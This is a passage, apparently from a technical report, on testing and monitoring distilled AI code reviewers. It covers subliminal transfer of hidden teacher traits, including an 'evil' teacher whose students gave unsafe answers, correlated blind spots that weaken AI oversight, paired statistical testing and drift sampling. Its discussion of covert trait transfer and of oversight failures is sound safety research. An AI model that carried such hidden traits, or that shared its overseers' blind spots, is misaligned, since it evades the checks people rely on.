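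A reviewer distilled from GPT might therefore be too lenient with code from a programming model also trained on GPT's output, because the code looks familiar. This study did not test code review, but QwQ-32B also favoured its own review comments when it judged MelcotCR.

### Traits that the data never mentions

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. In one version they told the teacher that it loved wolves and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A second copy of the model, the student, then trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about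 wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each question, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure reached 97.9% when the system prompt told the model that it was ChatGPT in both training and testing.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, let d be the small change in weights that makes the teacher love wolves. On a list of numbers, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. One training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

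dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. Training on numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights, and the preference can come along. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights.

Later work has weakened that condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested Pythia, a family of small research models, and OLMo, another open family. They counted a run as transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

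| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference when the student learns from text. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a shared base model matters because much of the signal depends on internal features specific to one model.

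The base model seems to matter less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. This is easier to explain than the result with numbers. Even if the text never mentions a bear, a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability at many points, and the student learns to match it. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* also treats transfer through full probabilities as expected. Matching probabilities can help a student reviewer learn how uncertain the teacher is, but it also makes it easier for hidden preferences to transfer.

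A student can also inherit a preference from a teacher that only scores its work. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, small student models wrote numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored their output. The students picked up the preference in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from a different model family from the student. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a judge's choices between pairs of answers can also pass on a preference, though less reliably for some animals than for others.

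A teacher's hidden traits show more clearly in students trained on more of its data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave teachers 16 different favourite animals and trained students on lists of numbers the teachers generated. With 1,000 lists, the teacher's favourite stood out in only 2 of the 16 students. With 40,000, it stood out in 14. They also instructed a teacher to be evil and trained students on its numbers. On 300 questions, LLM judges rated 33.7% of the answers unsafe after 40,000 examples, compared with 2.0% for a control student. A company that tests a student trained on a small pilot set could therefore miss a trait that appears after training on the full set.

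These results may not apply directly to a code reviewer. The researchers planted the traits deliberately, usually with an instruction that affected everything the teacher wrote. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method worked well in only one of four models and failed for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. Nief and colleagues found that the wolf preference almost disappeared when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. They also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, and most teams use LoRA anyway.

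Datadog trained on 186 investigations and Sentinel on 714 comments, far fewer examples than in most of these experiments. Each example did contain much more text than a list of numbers. With so few examples, mistakes in the reviews are probably a bigger problem than hidden traits.

### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested a trait the teacher already had. They work for CTGT, a San Francisco company that, according to Semafor, studies the inner workings of AI models for high-risk uses. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is a Chinese model that avoids or softens answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The student, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, trained only on the teacher's financial reasoning.

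To measure censorship, they paired each sensitive question with a similar one about another country. One pair covers the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. DeepSeek blamed the Chinese famine partly on the weather and declined to give a death toll, but blamed the Holodomor on Stalin and put the death toll at three to five million. Four LLM judges from different American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

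On 76 pairs about politics, DeepSeek scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese subjects than on the matched ones. The student's gap was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 after. CTGT reports that the student improved at finance and that one of its models scored 83.6% on a financial reasoning test, slightly above the much more expensive Kimi K3.

CTGT sells models like this to the finance industry, so it benefits from the finding that they don't inherit censorship. It has published the questions, scoring instructions and models, so others can check the result. The result is less informative because, in CTGT's control experiment, a student that learned from its own corrected answers did as well at finance as the one that learned from DeepSeek. The finance training may therefore have transferred very little that was specific to DeepSeek, whether useful or harmful.

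This is compatible with subliminal learning. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different base models, and the student learned from text. Tang and colleagues found only weak transfer under that combination. DeepSeek's censorship also depends on the subject, and a question about bond yields is unlikely to trigger it, whereas the teacher in the wolf experiment had its instruction in context while it wrote every list. CTGT's test might also miss a shift of a point or two.

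Bad traits can pass between model families. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and trained a Gemma student on 100,000 of its outputs, with every name removed. The student then ranked GPT first when asked which model it was. CTGT's student might also have become more censored if its training data had covered politics or general conversation. For a code reviewer, the finance result is reassuring about traits unrelated to code, but it has little bearing on a teacher that underrates security faults, because that error appears directly in the reviews the student copies.

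### When the author and the reviewer share a blind spot

Many companies now use one AI model to write code and another to review it. If both learned from the same teacher, the reviewer may miss the same mistakes that the coding model makes. For example, both might wrongly treat a library function as safe to call from several threads at once.

The effect can be large. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the figure is 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, for miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

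P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

which in this example is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

The same reasoning applies to an author and a reviewer. Suppose the author misunderstands 50 of 1,000 tasks and the reviewer would misunderstand 200. If the two sets are unrelated, the reviewer misses about 10 of the author's faults. If the reviewer's 200 include all of the author's 50, it misses all 50, though it might still catch 80% of the faults in code written by people.

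Studies of other tasks suggest that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that question difficulty explains little of this. With better teachers, companies may therefore have fewer errors to catch, but their reviewers may also be less independent.

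*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how much the models' weaknesses overlap, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much it helps to pair models from different families. They used 15 open models on true-or-false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a small classifier. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

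A strong reviewer from the same family as the first can be a better second check than a weak one from an unrelated family. For the two reviewers that each miss 20%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 8.2%. Replacing one of them with a reviewer that misses only 10%, at the original correlation, reduces it to 6.3%.

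### Ways to reduce inherited faults

Using several teachers helps if their mistakes differ. If three teachers each miss 20% of faults, a majority vote misses 10.4% when their misses are independent, but still 20% when they all miss the same faults. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, so a large panel may waste money. Mixing teachers is better at reducing the influence of one teacher's preferences. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of training data from a single teacher, though even a small share had some effect.

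Leakage was also much lower when the student learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers (5.2%) than from its written answers (23.6%). A team could start with reviews written by people and use the teacher only to rank alternatives. If a biased judge is already in use, a small set of human verdicts can help correct it. In one test on human-labelled comparisons, adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set reduced its bias towards its own students from 17.8 points to 7.3. Prompting it to avoid the bias didn't help, and neither did paraphrasing the answers first.

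Labels from later bug fixes are the most direct remedy for wrong answers, because they don't depend on the teacher. SWE-check learned from such labels without a teacher, and SRR-Judge surpassed its teacher after the researchers removed ratings that conflicted with outcomes. Neither study measured how many inherited faults its method prevented.

Correcting only some of the teacher's mistakes may not be enough. Suppose the teacher approved 100 changes that leave a file open, later fixes reveal 30 of them, and the team relabels those 30. If the student can't tell them from the other 70, it learns that such a change has a 30% chance of being faulty. If it reports only faults it considers more likely than not, it will still approve them all. The team should use each confirmed miss to find similar examples and relabel or remove those too. It also needs bug reports from users and outages, because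 if a company finds most of its bugs with the teacher, its records will underrepresent the kinds of bugs the teacher misses.

A distilled reviewer has two origins, its teacher and its base model, so a company that wants a reviewer from a different family than the model that wrote the code should check both. A Qwen model trained on GPT's reviews, for example, may share GPT's preferences and some of Qwen's blind spots. The evidence that separating families helps is fairly good for preference leakage and for hidden traits that pass through text, but weak for shared blind spots. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset, a far larger difference than the one between families. A company would do better to test several candidate reviewers on confirmed faults from its own coding model and pick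 the one that catches the most.

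## How should a distilled reviewer be tested before and after it takes over?

A company that wants to replace its teacher with a student has to compare the two case by case, because they can miss the same number of faults but different ones. It can run both reviewers on the same live changes, score them against faults that people confirm later, inspect the disagreements by hand, and then switch over in stages.

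### Running both reviewers side by side

At first, the teacher and the student review the same changes with the same diff, instructions and access to the repository, but developers see only the teacher's comments. If the teacher already reviews every change, running the student too adds little computing cost. At $0.02 a review, 8,000 student reviews cost $160.

The team should also run the teacher twice on a few hundred of these changes, because a language model's answers can vary between runs. If the teacher's two sets of answers differ on 8% of the faulty changes, a student whose answers differ from the teacher's on 10% is about as close as a copy could be. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise compares two samples from one model to measure how much they differ by chance.

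A company with 2,000 changes a month needs four months to collect 8,000 reviews. It can test the student sooner on old changes with known faults, provided the student didn't train on them. The copy of the repository used in the test must not contain the later fix. Yang and colleagues deleted all later history from theirs so that reviewers couldn't look up the answer.

### Scoring both against confirmed faults

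A test needs both bugs that developers fixed before merging because a reviewer pointed them out and bugs that were reported after merging. The best reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested listed 79.6% of the bugs people had caught before merging among its top five findings, but only 64.2% of those reported afterwards.

To use an escaped bug as a test case, the team has to find the change that introduced it. The usual method is to find the change that last edited the lines the fix altered. This often identifies the wrong change, since that edit may only have reformatted the line. Yang and colleagues had a model check 1,168 of these links between fixes and earlier changes, and it rejected 37% of them. They then inspected 40 of their final test cases by hand and judged 37 valid.

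Later fixes also arrive slowly. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months, all of them already present at the start. They estimate from the rate of fixing that the maintainers would fix 5,200 to 9,400 such bugs within five to ten years. A perfect bug finder would therefore have a measured precision of only 26% to 47% after 18 months. AI agents searched the same code, and a panel of models judged 84% of the findings that matched none of the collected bugs to be real. These agents searched whole repositories, not single changes, but a reviewer's finding may likewise be right even if nobody has fixed it yet.

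The silent run also biases the comparison toward the teacher. Developers see and act on the teacher's comments, so they soon confirm its correct findings. They don't see the student's comments, so a real fault that only the student found may look like a false alarm for months. Someone has to check these student-only findings directly.

### Why the results must be paired

Suppose the silent run contains 400 faulty changes, and the teacher finds 320 of them and the student 300. Very different results could produce those totals.

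| | Similar reviewers | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the fault | 290 | 240 |
| Only the teacher finds it | 30 | 80 |
| Only the student finds it | 10 | 60 |
| Neither finds it | 70 | 20 |

Only the faults that one reviewer found and the other missed carry information about which is better. If b is the number that only the teacher found and c the number that only the student found, McNemar's test calculates

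z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the two were equally good, a z value beyond 1.96 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The similar reviewers disagree on 40 faults, so z is 20/√40, or about 3.2, and the teacher is clearly better. The reviewers with unrelated errors disagree on 140, so z is 20/√140, or about 1.7, and the teacher's lead could be due to chance. A test that uses only the totals gives 1.7 in both cases.

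At a fault rate of 5%, 400 faulty changes require about 8,000 reviews. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed. For a test at the usual 5% level that detects a real gap 80% of the time, it comes to

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the gap in recall and d is the share of faults on which the reviewers disagree. For a gap of five points, the similar reviewers need about 306 faulty changes, or 6,100 reviews. The others need about 1,090, or 21,800 reviews. For a gap of two points, even the similar reviewers need about 39,000 reviews. On one public leaderboard, Kotawala found that paired tests typically needed less than half as many cases as unpaired ones.

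Published tests of code reviewers are often smaller than this. Pereira and colleagues used 174 code changes to test whether GPT-5.2 could improve its own reviews by revising them. They measured gains of 2.9 to 5.7 points, depending on the judge, but none was statistically significant.

A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the student is as good as its teacher. The company should decide beforehand the largest loss of recall it will accept, then check whether the whole 95% range for the loss stays within that limit. In the earlier example, where the student saves $0.18 a review and a missed fault costs $36, the limit is 10 points if false alarms don't change. The range is 1.9 to 8.1 points for the similar reviewers and −0.8 to 10.8 for the others. So the first student is clearly worse than its teacher but still worth using, while the second needs more testing because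 its loss could exceed the limit.

Counting changes from the same repository as if they were independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When Kotawala allowed for similar questions within each subject of a general knowledge test, the number of neighbouring pairs of models that the test couldn't separate rose from four to six out of nine. Checking the result every week and stopping as soon as it looks good also overstates the evidence. A team should fix the end date in advance or use a stricter threshold.

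### Reading the disagreements

Suppose the teacher flags 480 of 8,000 changes, the student flags 450, and both flag 350. That leaves 230 changes that only one of them flagged. Checking them all costs about $5,200 at 15 minutes each and $90 an hour. The team should also check a sample of the changes on which the two models agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), two people read each change and marked each review comment keep, drop or unsure. They gave the most weight to whether the author later changed the code in question, then to replies such as "good catch" or a correct rebuttal, and then to a direct check of the claim against the code and its documentation. In a silent run, only the direct check is fair to both reviewers, because developers never had a chance to answer the student. Checkers should therefore give little weight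 to replies and later edits when comparing the two.

They also shouldn't know which model wrote a finding. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, hid from software maintainers whether a person or an AI had written the code they were judging. It also used patches known to be good as a baseline, to adjust for noise in the maintainers' decisions. A team can create a similar baseline by mixing in a few findings it already knows to be right or wrong.

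The purpose of reading the disagreements is to sort them by cause. If the student misses 30 faults that the teacher finds, the misses might be unrelated, or 25 of them might involve a second file that the student never opened. In the latter case, better training examples could fix the problem, or a rule could send such changes to the teacher.

### Switching over in stages

The student should start with small changes that do a single thing, since these are easier to review. Yang and colleagues recommend cheaper reviewers for them. The team might let the student comment on a random tenth of these changes while the teacher keeps running silently on that tenth. Random assignment lets the team compare how often developers act on each reviewer's comments. If the results hold, the student can take over half of the small changes, then all of them, and then larger ones.

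Before the switch starts, the team should write down what would stop it. That might be one severe fault that the student passed and the teacher caught, or a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of comments that developers act on. The team has to keep the teacher's setup working until the last stage has run for a while. If the student is ever allowed to approve changes without a person, that should be the last step. Yang and colleagues tested frontier models, and even for those they support fully automatic review only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

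### Building the test sets

Live changes contain too few unusual cases to test everything, so the team also needs prepared test sets. It can use them to reject a poor student model before the silent run begins.

| Test set | How to build it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults | Trace fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs | Recall in ordinary use |
| Planted faults | Put a known mistake into a sound change | Faults and written rules with few real examples |
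| Clean changes | Pick changes that people checked and nobody later repaired | False alarms |
| Unfamiliar repositories | Keep whole repositories out of training | Loss of accuracy on new code |
| Rare, severe faults | Collect past incidents and write variants | Misses that the company can't afford |
| Meaning-preserving edits | Rename or reformat code, and add harmful look-alikes | Stability of the verdict |

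The real faults used for testing should be newer than the training data and resemble the company's own. In the private repositories that Yang and colleagues tested, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the public ones. A student model that does well on public cases may have had little training in opening other files to find bugs.

Planted faults are usually easier to find than real ones, so recall still has to be estimated on real faults. With planted faults, though, the team knows what is wrong and can choose the type. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) used 30 changes to copies of well-known open-source projects, 25 with planted faults and five without. The researchers wrote the scoring rule for each fault before they submitted the change, and confirmed that the rule detected the fault in the new version of the code but not in the old one. Some faults broke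 a project's own conventions, such as a ban on console output in certain code. Faults like these are a good test of whether a student can apply a rule that was absent from its training.

Labels need checking even when they come from automatic tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* audited three published sets of correct and buggy programs. In one set, the tests defined a checking function but never called it, so all 533 supposedly correct programs passed, and so did 252 buggy ones. Once the function was called, no buggy program passed, but 26 of the "correct" ones failed. In another set, 35 of 40 buggy programs passed the published tests. A student model that called those 35 programs correct would have been marked wrong, even though nothing in the tests supported the "buggy" label.

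Test sets usually contain a much larger share of faulty changes than live work does. *Sphinx* (2026), for example, has 450 faulty changes and 50 clean ones for each of five programming languages. If a reviewer flagged 60% of faulty changes and 5% of clean ones, 99% of its flags would be right on that mix, but only 39% would be right in live use if 5% of changes were faulty. The team should measure the reviewer's flag rates on faulty and clean changes separately, then use them to calculate precision (the share of flags that are right) for its own fault rate.

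For rare, severe faults, even a perfect score on a small set proves little. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

If a student catches all 30 authentication bugs in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, it would have to catch 300 out of 300. Few companies have had 300 such bugs, so most will need to plant variants, and the limit will then apply only to bugs like the planted ones. A cheaper precaution is to send every change that touches authentication to the teacher.

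The last set pairs harmless edits with harmful look-alikes, so that a student can't pass by ignoring every name. Tests should also cover the descriptions that developers attach to their changes. In a case from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model that Yang and colleagues tested approved a faulty condition, because the description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was meant to do. Giving the student the same diff with an accurate description, a misleading one and none would show how much it relies on the description.

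### What public benchmarks count as a fault

Public benchmarks can help a team choose a base model or rule out a weak student, but each defines a fault differently.

The offline part of Martian's *Code Review Bench* is the 50-change set on which Haiku found more issues than Sonnet. A language model decides whether each of a reviewer's comments matches a problem on a human-verified list, so a correct comment about a problem missing from the list lowers the reviewer's precision. The list has also varied in length. Kumar and colleagues counted 136 issues, and Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* gives 173.

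Because models may have seen those 50 changes in training, Martian also collects new ones that review bots have commented on. For these, a fault is something the developer fixed after the bot's review. Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that the bot had suggested. This recall is probably too high, because it leaves out bugs that neither the bot nor the developer noticed. Developers also make some fixes because the bot suggested them, and those fixes then count in its favour.

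*SWE-PRBench* (2026) uses the comments human reviewers left on 350 changes. Qodo, which sells a code reviewer, planted 580 issues in 100 real changes and reported that its own product did best. The table compares these approaches with those described above.

| Benchmark | What counts as a fault | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Martian, offline | An issue on a list verified by people | Valid findings outside the list count as false alarms |
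| Martian, online | Something the developer fixed after the bot's review | Leaves out faults that nobody noticed |
| *SWE-PRBench* | A comment by a human reviewer | Repeats the reviewers' oversights and tastes |
| *Sphinx* | A difference between the submitted and the merged code | Some edits fix nothing |
| Qodo | A planted defect | Planted defects may be easier than real ones |
| Pereira and colleagues | A reported bug, traced to one earlier change | One known bug per change, Python only |
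| Yang and colleagues | A bug fixed before or after merging | Measures recall, not false alarms |

Bugs that people confirmed and fixed are the best standard for testing whether a distilled reviewer can replace its teacher, because the labels don't depend on what an AI reviewer happened to mention. A reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues found that 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but that it detected 8.1% of the known defects.

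Scoring rules can also change the rankings. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* notes that two vendors, Greptile and Augment, used the same repositories and got completely different rankings. According to Qodo, Greptile counted whether a product caught one target bug per change and ignored unrelated false alarms, while Augment added more issues to the list and also measured precision. DeepSource and Qodo compete in this market, but anyone can check the rules. Yang and colleagues advise companies to build a benchmark from their own repositories by the same method, which is clearly the better test for a student trained on one company's code.

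### Writing a Distillation Loss Statement

Wang proposes that anyone who releases a student publish a short Distillation Loss Statement with eight items. Here is one for an imagined reviewer at a payments company.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Comments on changes in 12 Python and Go repositories. A developer approves every merge. |
| Primary metric | Recall on 400 confirmed faults: 75%, against 80% for the teacher |
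| Critical abilities beyond the metric | Applying new written rules, following data across files, knowing when to escalate |
| Preservation targets | The teacher's full searches, and the split of its votes as a label for confidence |
| Stress tests | 100 planted rule violations, two repositories kept out of training, 300 clean changes, 200 renamed ones |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Finds 60 of the rule violations, against 95 for the teacher. Nobody has tested whether its explanations are faithful. |
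| Accepted losses and intended differences | Can't review Java, which the company doesn't use. Ignores typos, which the teacher reports. |
| Deployment implication | The teacher reviews all changes to authentication, and any change that a new rule covers until the student has trained on it. |

The most useful entries are the sixth and the last, because they link a measured weakness to a decision. A manager who read only the second entry would see a five-point loss and might conclude that the student could enforce next month's rules.

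One objection is that the measuring costs too much and that teams will do it differently. Wang replies that the statement should standardise the questions and let each team set its own thresholds, since an acceptable loss depends on the use. A team should measure the losses that matter where a suitable test exists and say where none does. This reply addresses inconsistency better than cost, because the imagined team had to build several hundred test cases, which could cost more than training the student. Wang accepts short statements for low-risk uses, and a few lines would be enough for a tool that only suggests comments on one stable repository.

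Wang answers another objection, that nobody can account for what a student lost if the teacher is a closed model, by arguing that the teacher's behaviour is still observable. A team can ask the same question many times, record which tools the teacher uses, and see where it declines to answer. The team should then acknowledge in the statement what remains hidden. The reply is sound, but repeated questions can be expensive. With twenty reviews of one change, a team can estimate the teacher's probability of calling it faulty to within about 11 percentage points (one standard error). Doing this for 200 changes costs $800 with the teacher priced at $0.20 per review and $80,000 with the one priced at $20. The team should also keep the answers, because the provider may change or withdraw the model.

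### Watching for drift

A student's weights don't change after launch, but the code, the rules and the software around it do. The company should therefore keep sending a small random sample of code changes to the teacher, however confident the student is. With 20,000 changes a month, a 2% sample is 400 reviews and costs $80 at $0.20 each. People check the cases where the student and teacher disagree.

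Such a sample reveals a loss of recall slowly. If 5% of changes are faulty, it contains only about 20 faults a month, so a fall in recall from 60% to 50% means two fewer catches. Other figures show a change sooner. If the student normally flags 1,200 of 20,000 changes but flags only 1,000 in one month, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The share of cases it escalates, its average confidence and the share of its comments that developers act on are also worth plotting.

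None of these figures is enough to identify the cause, since a lower flag rate could mean that developers are writing better code. Running a fixed test set every month helps to narrow it down. If the student's score drops, something in the setup has changed, such as the instructions, a search tool or the way the model is compressed. If the score holds but the student disagrees more with the teacher on live changes, either the code has changed or the provider has altered the teacher. Running the teacher again on old cases would show which one changed.

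Retraining makes sense when new code or new rules cause the problem, while a fault in the setup calls for a repair. A team might decide in advance to retrain when a new programming language or repository accounts for more than 5% of changes, when the student fails to apply a written rule in a planted test, or when a severe fault that the teacher would have caught gets past the student.

A retrained student has to pass the paired test again, against the student it replaces. Yang and colleagues found that switching to a model with better overall results could still cause regressions of 8.9%, meaning bugs that the old model caught and the new one missed. When the new model was Claude Opus 5, regressions were at most 1.2%. To catch such losses, the team can add half of its newly confirmed misses to the training data and keep the other half for testing.

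### The faults that nobody checks

The easiest way to monitor a reviewer is to track what developers do with its comments. The software company Atlassian trained a model to choose which AI review comments to post, and the company counts a comment as successful if the code's author then changes the line in question. This measure suits the task of choosing comments, but it can't reveal faults the reviewer missed, because it only covers lines that received a comment.

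A student can seem to improve while it gets worse. Suppose it first flags 60 changes and catches 30 of 50 faults, for a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.60. Later, with 50 faults again, it flags only 30 changes, 20 of them correctly. Precision has risen to 0.67 and recall has fallen to 0.40, but a company that checks only flagged changes can measure only precision. If the company also retrains the student on those checks, the student gets many examples of false alarms and none of the faults it misses, so it will probably flag even fewer changes.

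The random sample corrects this because it includes changes that the student passed. Each fault found in a 2% sample represents about 50 faults. If the student flagged 600 real faults in a month and the sample contains eight that it missed, the company can estimate that the student missed about 400 in total, which gives a recall of 0.60.

The team can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling risky changes more heavily. It might check 10% of the passed changes that touch payments and 1% of the rest, counting each fault in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 100. Escalated cases can't replace this sample, however many there are, because they leave out the faults the student confidently missed.
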